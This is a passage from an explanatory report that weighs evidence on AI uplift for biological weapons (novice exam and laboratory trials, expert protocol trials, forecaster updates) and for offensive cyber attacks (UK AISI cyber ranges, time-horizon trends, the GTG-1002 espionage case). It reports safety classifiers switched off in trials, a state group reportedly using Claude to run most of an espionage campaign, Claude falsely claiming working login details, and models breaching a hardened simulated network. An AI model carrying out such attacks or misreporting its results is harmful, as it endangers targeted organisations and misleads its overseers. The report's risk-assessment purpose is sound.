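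The novices with models had 4.16 times the controls' odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for the controls, so the uplift ratio U from the first section is about 3.5. They beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the VCT, they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without models. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, compared with 31% for experts and 10.4% for novices without models. The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

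This is good evidence that models can help beginners answer hard biology questions. The interval is well above 1, and assisted novices did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. But the experts they beat had no models, and experts with models might have done much better. Only ten people answered the written questions, which include all the tests with expert scores. Each answered many questions, which makes the averages steadier, but ten people are still not a good sample of possible attackers. Some participants also had experience in evaluating models and writing prompts.

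The only set of tasks without a gain was an expert-level design problem in virology. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting a paper they already had. If so, models help on other tasks partly by searching very well, which is less useful to someone who already knows what to read. The result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

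Overconfidence is a more practical limit. When novices said they were 100% sure, those with assistance were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35% of the time. A novice who is certain of a wrong answer has no reason to check it, and in a long laboratory procedure that mistake can ruin everything that follows, whereas on an exam it would only lose one mark.

However, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly double the assisted novices' score, so the novices left much of the available help unused. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. An attacker who learned to do that could gain more than the trial shows, even if the models didn't improve.

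Safeguards seem to have made little difference. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Many test questions may not have looked dangerous enough to trigger a refusal, so this figure doesn't show that the safeguards failed nine times in ten. Still, it is a reason for caution about the 0.4% forecast, which assumed that protections against jailbreaking were in place.

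### Trials with biologists

A novice who triples a very low score may still be nowhere near a workable plan. Anthropic has therefore also run trials with trained biologists, and reports them in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. In one kind of trial, biologists write a detailed virology protocol with a model's help, and graders count the critical failures, meaning mistakes that would stop it from working. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these averages:

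| Model assisting the biologists | Critical failures per protocol |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, on planning a catastrophic biological scenario, the graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

Biologists who used Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than those who used the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful at this task, but the difference seems more likely to be noise, since the groups in such trials are usually small. Biologists who used Mythos Preview made 1.3 fewer critical failures on average than those who used Opus 4.5, so the improvement is less certain than the comparison with Opus 4.6 would suggest.

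Even a real improvement of this size would be hard to see in the number of workable protocols. If critical failures occurred independently and at random, which is a simplification, about 0.14% of protocols would have none at an average of 6.6 failures per protocol, and about 1.4% would have none at an average of 4.3. Workable protocols would be ten times as common, but a group of ten biologists would still produce none 87% of the time. A result of "no complete protocols" is therefore consistent both with a model that adds almost nothing and with one that makes a workable protocol ten times as likely.

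The worked example gave its imaginary group an 80% chance of forming a workable plan. That looks generous given these results, in which biologists with one of the strongest models of early 2026 still averaged more than four critical failures. A real group could revise its plan over months, which the trials do not capture. But if the true chance is low, planning is one of the steps most likely to fail, and better models could raise the total by far more than the factor of 1.25 that the example allowed. The absence of workable plans is therefore more reassuring about the model in the trial than about its successors.

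*Claude Mythos Preview*, from the same third party, says that the specialists who probed Mythos Preview gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, described as a "force multiplier", and that none gave it the top rating. They found that it saved experts time with specific information but over-engineered its proposals and judged feasibility badly.

In its later cards, Anthropic is more concerned about people who already have skills and money. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise. In June 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.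 Surveys and trials built around novices would largely miss a change in how much models help skilled or well-resourced people.

Conclusions about the newest models depend more on sessions with people than on exam scores. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, finds that most of Anthropic's case for placing that model below the novel-weapons threshold comes from the model's failures in sessions with experts and non-experts. The model fell short in strategic judgment, original ideas and well-calibrated technical advice.

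The exams deserve less weight when nearly every new frontier model beats the experts. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the VCT, more than two and a half times the expert average. The next model will probably beat the experts too, whether or not it gives large uplift, so its pass would barely change the probability of large uplift. The first pass, in 2025, was informative because hardly anyone expected it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that outsiders know very little about the quality of most developers' own biology tests, and that these tests arguably leave out the physical bottlenecks behind the most sceptical experts' doubts.

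## What changed when novices were tested in a real laboratory?

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with a model more than tripled their scores on written biology questions. Whether novices could also do the work by hand was largely a matter of opinion until the summer of 2025. That summer, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about half of them with access to the best AI models of the time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of the novices with models completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

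### What the novices had to do

The tasks stood in for reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), join pieces of DNA into two ring-shaped molecules called plasmids (molecular cloning), and use human cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. There was also a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a later exercise in measuring RNA.

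Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

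The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The developers' safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) were switched off, so the classifiers cannot explain the result. All participants took a four-hour course in using models before they were randomly assigned to a group.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
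|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The P-value for the core tasks was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time.

Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit, with a P-value of 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. This is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four individual tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if models had no effect, four independent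 comparisons would have up to a 19% chance of producing at least one P-value below 0.05.

Hong and colleagues also split the tasks after the warm-up into steps and counted how many people completed each step. The group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of cloning. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. With more time, some of those people might have finished, but others might have stayed stuck, since the group's lead in cloning disappeared at the last and most important step.

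Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI assistance makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, is 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. It still probably gives the best single estimate of the effect, which suggests a modest benefit.

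### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead, with a completion rate of 7.8%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* warns that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, which left the trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12%. By the same kind of calculation, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

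The nine successes rule out some hypotheses much better than others. Four successes among 77 people are far more probable if the true success rate with models is 7% than if it is 25%:

(0.07 / 0.25)^4 × (0.93 / 0.75)^73 ≈ 40,000

The first factor compares how well the two rates explain the four successes, and the second compares how well they explain the 73 failures. A likelihood ratio of 40,000 is overwhelming evidence against a 25% success rate among novices like these, using these models on these tasks. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the effect that many people expected, but weak evidence on whether models help a little. If each hypothesis is given the baseline rate that suits it best, the two groups' results are only about 2.6 times as likely if models make no difference as they are if models double the success rate.

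The successes were also concentrated in a few people. Participants could try virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who managed both cloning and virus production had completed the core tasks. If success at cloning and success at virus production were unrelated, about 2.8% of the group with models and 2.2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual rates were about two and three times as high, respectively. A few unusually capable or persistent people seem to have done well at everything, so the main result depends partly on how many of them were randomly assigned to each group.

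A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran into a different problem. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to put a gene into bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur 26% of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, which makes four and two. (The paper gives a total of three for the internet group, which does not match its own count.)

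Experts at Los Alamos helped anyone who got stuck, so the novices probably succeeded more often than they would have alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups and recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model. The Active Site tasks met that condition, but almost nobody could complete them with a model either. Measuring progress step by step partly solves this problem, because people who fail the whole task can still differ in how far they got.

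### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

Experts write the questions in biology tests, but a novice in a laboratory has to think of what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. An early version of the Los Alamos study used a form of ChatGPT that could take video and audio. It often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, which someone who knew the equipment would have ignored.

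Text may also be a poor way to teach manual skills. In the Active Site trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without models grew more confident that models would have helped.

Some of the gap between test scores and laboratory results came from the models' errors rather than the novices' lack of manual skill. Cell culture had the highest success rate of the three core tasks in both groups, although experts had expected it to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Most participants failed at cloning, which involves analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right fragments and chemicals. People do this work largely on a computer, and the models made many of their mistakes there. Participants with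 models asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Newer models could reduce these errors even if novices' manual skills did not improve.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that a model did much better at cloning when trained scientists did the practical work. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure, scientists tried them, and the model used the results to propose more. The final procedure produced 79 times as many verified clones as the standard one from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, and a new combination of enzymes contributed a factor of 2.6.

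The figure of 79 does not measure uplift, because no comparison group of scientists tried to improve the procedure without the model. It also applies to only one set-up. The novices in the Active Site trial had GPT-5 too, for roughly the last two weeks, but their success rate at cloning stayed low. The same model may help people far more if they can carry out its suggestions reliably. OpenAI had a robot run one of the improved procedures. The robot achieved a similar relative improvement to the human scientists but produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies, so a machine could already replace some of the manual skill, though not very well.

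### How forecasters responded

The survey of 77 forecasters mentioned in the last section focused on this trial. Before anyone had seen the results, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of novices would complete the core tasks. The median forecast was 12% for novices with the internet alone and 27% for those with models.

The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without a model and 16% with one. The virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, though this gap may be partly noise because there were only 17 of them. But the virologists' forecasts imply that models would make success only about 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how often novices would succeed, with or without a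 model.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, having seen the result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Seeing one another's forecasts may explain some of the fall, since the range of estimates also narrowed.

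A fall of a third looks small next to a likelihood ratio of 40,000. A forecaster who had thought success rates of 7% and 25% equally likely should now give 25% a probability of about 1 in 40,000, which can hardly fall further. If the risk of an outbreak were proportional to novices' success rate with models, the drop from the expected 27% to the actual 5.2% should have cut an estimate of 0.3% to about 0.06%.

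The estimate fell much less because novices with models are only one possible source of an outbreak. The survey question also counted accidents, such as a leak from a research laboratory, and attacks by states or trained scientists. Suppose a forecaster's 0.3% consisted of 0.12% from novices with models and 0.18% from everything else. If only the first part shrinks, in proportion to laboratory success, the new total is

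0.18% + 0.12% × (5.2 / 27) ≈ 0.20%

The split is invented, and it treats the panel's medians as one person's views. But it shows that the observed fall is about what we would expect if novices using models had accounted for two-fifths of the risk. Parry and colleagues also found that forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus notably more than their estimates of an outbreak, which fits this explanation. Even for the risk from novices, the trial left most of the conditions for an outbreak untested, including whether anyone intends harm, could get the materials, or would get past the defences.

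The forecasters would react more strongly to a bad result. They imagined a repeat of the trial with 2026 models in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Their median outbreak estimate in that case was 0.7%. Under the invented split above, a 25% success rate would only bring the total back to about 0.29%. So the forecasters would apparently conclude more from such a result than that novices had become better at bench work, perhaps because a model that good would also help skilled people and help with other steps.

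They also thought a result like that was unlikely. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. A small fall after a likely result can offset a large rise after an unlikely one, so the two reactions are consistent with the rule that possible updates must balance.

### The earlier panel's 1.5%

The 2025 study and the later survey used different panels and slightly different questions, but their estimates are far apart. The experts in the 2025 study gave 1.5% for AI that matched a top team of virologists on paper, a level that o3, one of the models in the trial, had already reached. After the trial, the later panel's median was 0.2%, less than a seventh of the earlier figure.

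The panels gave much closer estimates of the risk if novices succeeded in practice. The earlier experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The later panel put it at 1.3% if half the novices in a repeat of the trial completed the core tasks. Those tasks are easier than making influenza virus, so the two estimates are not exactly comparable. Still, the panels seem to disagree mainly about how much a written test reveals about practical ability, and the trial's results support the later panel on that question.

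### The wrong people?

One objection to the trial is that novices are the wrong people to test. Somebody with partial training knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer and may need help with only one or two steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Some past attackers had advanced scientific training, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. If models help such people first, a trial with novices could still find little benefit after the danger has grown.

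The usual argument for testing novices is that they vastly outnumber trained biologists. If the wish to cause mass death is equally common in both groups, and there are a thousand novices for every trained biologist, then novices pose the greater risk unless a trained person is more than a thousand times as likely to succeed. On the core tasks alone, even a trained person who always succeeded would be only about 17 times as likely to succeed as novices with a 6% success rate. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and told participants what to make. Training and a job in a laboratory may make a much bigger difference at those steps. The larger number of novices is therefore a good reason to test them, but not to test only them.

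Trials with experts are harder to run. A METR researcher who helped run the Active Site trial notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success at original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure. The researcher also regards the trial as direct evidence about only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

### Poor use of the models

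The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. Four in ten people in the group with models never uploaded an image, although showing a model a photograph of unhealthy cells is an obvious way to get help. Nobody had built software around the models to guide a beginner through a procedure. Participants could use the models only during their sessions, whereas an attacker might have many months to practise.

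Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used AI more, or uploaded more images to it, did better at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. This evidence is weak because people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. Their cloning task was simpler than real cloning, they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product from start to finish, and the virus is easier to produce than influenza. A novice who completed all three core tasks would still be far from having a weapon. It is hard to say whether these simplifications outweigh the participants' poor use of the models. METR's researcher thinks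 nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in real conditions.

### Models that are now old

The trial's main models date from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed. The trial's most lasting contribution may be its measured baseline of about 7% for novices without AI. METR points out that people disagreed widely about what these novices could do before the trial, and future trials can now start from that figure.

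METR's researcher proposes running such trials about every six months. Four new frontier models came out during this one, so a trial for each release seems impractical. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of developing a large biology test. But it took four people more than a year of full-time work, and the researcher considers the shortage of suitable staff a bigger obstacle than money.

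Nobody has repeated the trial yet, so the forecast of 7% for 2026 models is the closest thing to an estimate of what a repeat would find. This panel had just overestimated AI in laboratory work, whereas the earlier panel had underestimated it on written tests by at least five years. The low laboratory result surprised the forecasters, and they may have lowered their expectations too far in response.

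## Have gains in offensive cyber skill raised the estimates?

The forecasters who saw the laboratory trial's results lowered their estimates a little, but official advice on cybersecurity has moved the other way. In December 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Two OpenAI models had just broken into a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected to withstand attack for much longer.

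Hacking tests can cover the execution of an attack as well as the planning, because the model enters the commands itself. This is an advantage over the biology tests, in which novices had to carry out a model's advice by hand in the laboratory and most of them failed. However, most hacking tests don't include a defender trying to stop the attack.

### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles like the ones OpenAI gave gpt-oss. AISI grades its puzzles by how much experience a person would need to solve them. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time.

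Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", the 32-step cyber range on which it later tested Kimi K3. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. But the Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer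 version is more capable, and it means that a risk estimate can go out of date even when no new model has been announced.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single puzzles | One skill at a time | Linking steps into an attack |
| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | A long attack on a weakly protected network | Getting in, active defenders, any penalty for setting off alarms |
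| Zero Energy (December 2026) | Finding a route through a well-protected network | Human defenders, cloud services, real users |

### The cyber time horizon

AISI also estimates a time horizon for its puzzles, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI mainly uses a rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it should succeed four times in five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

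H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. After a year, the horizon would be 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. On the faster trend, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to about 40 minutes by April 2026. The frontier trend was somewhat higher, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking at the time. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours. A test cannot measure the limit of a model that passes every task, so AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

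The doubling time is uncertain. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Removing any one model from the data changes the estimate from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that developers count to measure usage), compared with up to 100 million on the ranges, so its figures understate what the models could do with more tokens.

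Other groups get similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's tests of general software work. This agreement suggests the calculations are right, but the studies use much the same method, so a flaw in it would affect them all.

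A horizon eight times as long does not make a successful attack eight times as likely. An increase matters most when it takes the horizon past the length of a whole attack, because a model can then do alone what previously needed a skilled person. Once a model can break into most weakly defended networks, a longer horizon adds little to the risk for those networks, though it may let the model break into better defended ones.

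### A network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range meant to be harder than its earlier ones, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. The designers of Zero Energy planted none and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes the designers had not put there.

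Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the true success rate were below about 78%, twelve successes in twelve runs would happen less than 5% of the time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model fees for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released only about two and a half months earlier.

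AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). As with o3's early success against the virologists, either the models had improved faster or the test was easier than expected.

Some evidence suggests that the test was easier. An error in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details, so they skipped much of the work of getting in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as describing this as "a position of assumed compromise". The range also ran without one of the usual Windows security features, and its software lacked the latest updates.

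Still, these faults did not make the range easy enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other tests also show a jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges built on real systems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so it is not fully independent. The results suggest that both explanations are partly right, since GPT-6 Astra breaks into one hardened network every time but still fails 140 of the 226 challenges.

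It is hard to say whether Zero Energy was easier or harder to attack than a typical company. Real networks are larger, depend on cloud services and contain old equipment. These differences may confuse a model or give it more ways in. The NCSC's Peter Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

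### What a watching defender would change

In none of these ranges did a person watch for intruders and throw them out. Haigh warned that the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A simple calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose defenders have a probability q of catching the intruder at each step. If the model never makes a technical mistake, an attack of n steps succeeds with probability

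(1 − q)^n

For an attack of 32 steps, this is 72% if q is 1%, 19% if q is 5%, and 3.4% if q is 10%. So a model that finishes every undefended range might succeed against real defenders most of the time or hardly ever, depending on q, which the ranges do not measure.

But a low success rate gives less protection when attempts are cheap. At 3.4%, an attacker would need about 29 attempts for each success, which would cost roughly $4,900 if each attempt cost $168. A criminal gang that can choose among thousands of companies might pay this, but a spy who wants to get into one particular ministry can't ignore 28 failures, because each one alerts the defenders. The lack of human defenders in the tests is therefore more reassuring for a well-guarded bank than for a small firm where nobody is watching the network.

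An attacker would also need access to a suitable model. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. It also did not measure how much the models help a human attacker.

### What the official estimates said

In the NCSC's formal assessments, words of probability have fixed meanings. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, and "likely" means 55 to 75%. Its assessments of AI, published in January 2024 and May 2025, are therefore close to a series of recorded estimates. Two judgements from 2026 come from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* and The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*. The last row of the table comes from Haigh's December post, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), as Help Net Security reports it.

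| Date | Judgement | Probability term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain |
| May 2025 | AI will keep making parts of an intrusion more effective, so attacks will become more frequent and intense | Almost certain |
| June 2026 | By 2028, attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | Likely |
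| November 2026 | Before 2028, a ransomware attack on the UK will use AI-powered malware | Highly likely |
| December 2026 | The newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own | "Perhaps likely" |

The 2024 judgement was already at the top of the scale, so no test result could have raised it. The three judgements from 2026 have lower probabilities, but they are also much more specific. Someone who is 95% sure that attacks will increase could expect a 5% increase or a fivefold one. None of these judgements gives the size of the increase or the probability of a catastrophe. The tests have clearly raised the NCSC's estimate of what an attacker could automate, but the agency hasn't published an estimate that would let anyone calculate how much the danger of a catastrophic attack has grown.

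NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In the chain from the first section, these gains raise the number of attempts and their chance of success but do not change intent. Ransomware gangs want victims who can pay, so making the gangs faster mostly leads to more ransomware attacks. A catastrophic attack also requires an attacker who wants a catastrophe or who loses control of a smaller attack.

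### Attacks outside the tests

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to run an espionage campaign. According to Anthropic, the group, which it called GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats this as the moment when AI moved from helping hackers to running attacks itself. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a large cybersecurity business, and its report argues for more spending on cyber defence and offence.

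Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little proof and had not released the technical traces that would have let other companies look for the same intruders in their own systems. Only Anthropic had the full logs, so outsiders could not check the figure of 80 to 90%. Anthropic might benefit if people think its model is powerful, although it was also embarrassing to admit that spies had used it. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, which counts against the more dramatic reading.

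Even if every detail is right, the case does not measure uplift, because a state hacking group could presumably have attacked 30 organisations without Claude, given more staff or time. The dispute also matters less than it did in 2025, since AISI has now watched models complete long attacks under controlled conditions. The case is still useful evidence on whether serious attackers choose to rely on these systems, which a cyber range can't test.

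In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, had to help with 337 of them, and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. It had counted 204 nationally significant incidents the year before. If it used the same definition in both years, serious incidents fell by more than half in the same year that models became able to finish The Last Ones.

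That fall does not prove that AI is harmless, because a few large campaigns can dominate one year's count. Things may also have changed since. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase could come from victims and investigators looking harder for signs of AI, particularly after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions made the news. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some of the department's services were still offline a week later and that the prime minister called the attack "AI-enabled". That label could cover anything from a well-written deceptive email to an attack that a model ran alone.

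### How much of the losses can AI explain?

Losses that victims reported to the FBI almost tripled from about $3.5 billion in 2019 to about $10.3 billion in 2022, then doubled to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The rise after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 is not enough to show that AI increased losses, because they were growing faster before then.

Any estimate of AI's share depends on how much losses would have grown without it. If losses had kept growing as they did from 2019 to 2022, they would have reached about $30 billion in 2025, more than they actually did, so this assumption attributes none of the rise to AI. But growth might have slowed without AI, because the earlier period included the pandemic, when people moved much of their lives online. If losses would otherwise have grown by 15% a year, they would have reached about $15.7 billion, which is $5.3 billion below the actual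 total. AI would then account for at most that $5.3 billion, or half of the rise, because other causes may also have contributed.

Much of the FBI's total comes from fraud, such as fake investment schemes in which criminals persuade people to send money. AI can help with fraud by writing convincing messages or imitating a voice, but these schemes depend little on the ability to break through a 32-step network. No model had finished The Last Ones before 2026, so the 2025 losses can't reflect that ability. They provide weak evidence about AI fraud and almost none about autonomous hacking.

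### Do defenders gain as much?

A model that can find a weakness for an attacker can also find it for the defender. Defenders have some advantages, because they can examine their own source code and settings and test software before releasing it. Fixing a flaw also stops every attacker who would have used it.

AISI has used frontier models defensively, to look for weaknesses, and reports that every model found some worth fixing. One weakness could be exploited only by combining five separate steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

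Anthropic used the same reasoning when it limited access to Mythos Preview, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws that people had overlooked. Anthropic announced the model alongside Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a testing alliance with rival AI labs and other companies.

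Closed models have a fairly short lead over open-weight ones in cyber skill. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

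Finding a flaw helps only once the people running the software have installed a patch. If half of the remaining vulnerable organisations install it every two months, 18% are still exposed after five months. If half do so every six months, 56% are. Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, and models are increasingly good at turning known flaws into working attacks. In the short run, finding many new flaws at once could therefore harm organisations that patch slowly, even while it protects those that patch quickly. This is presumably why the NCSC now recommends installing patches within hours instead of days.

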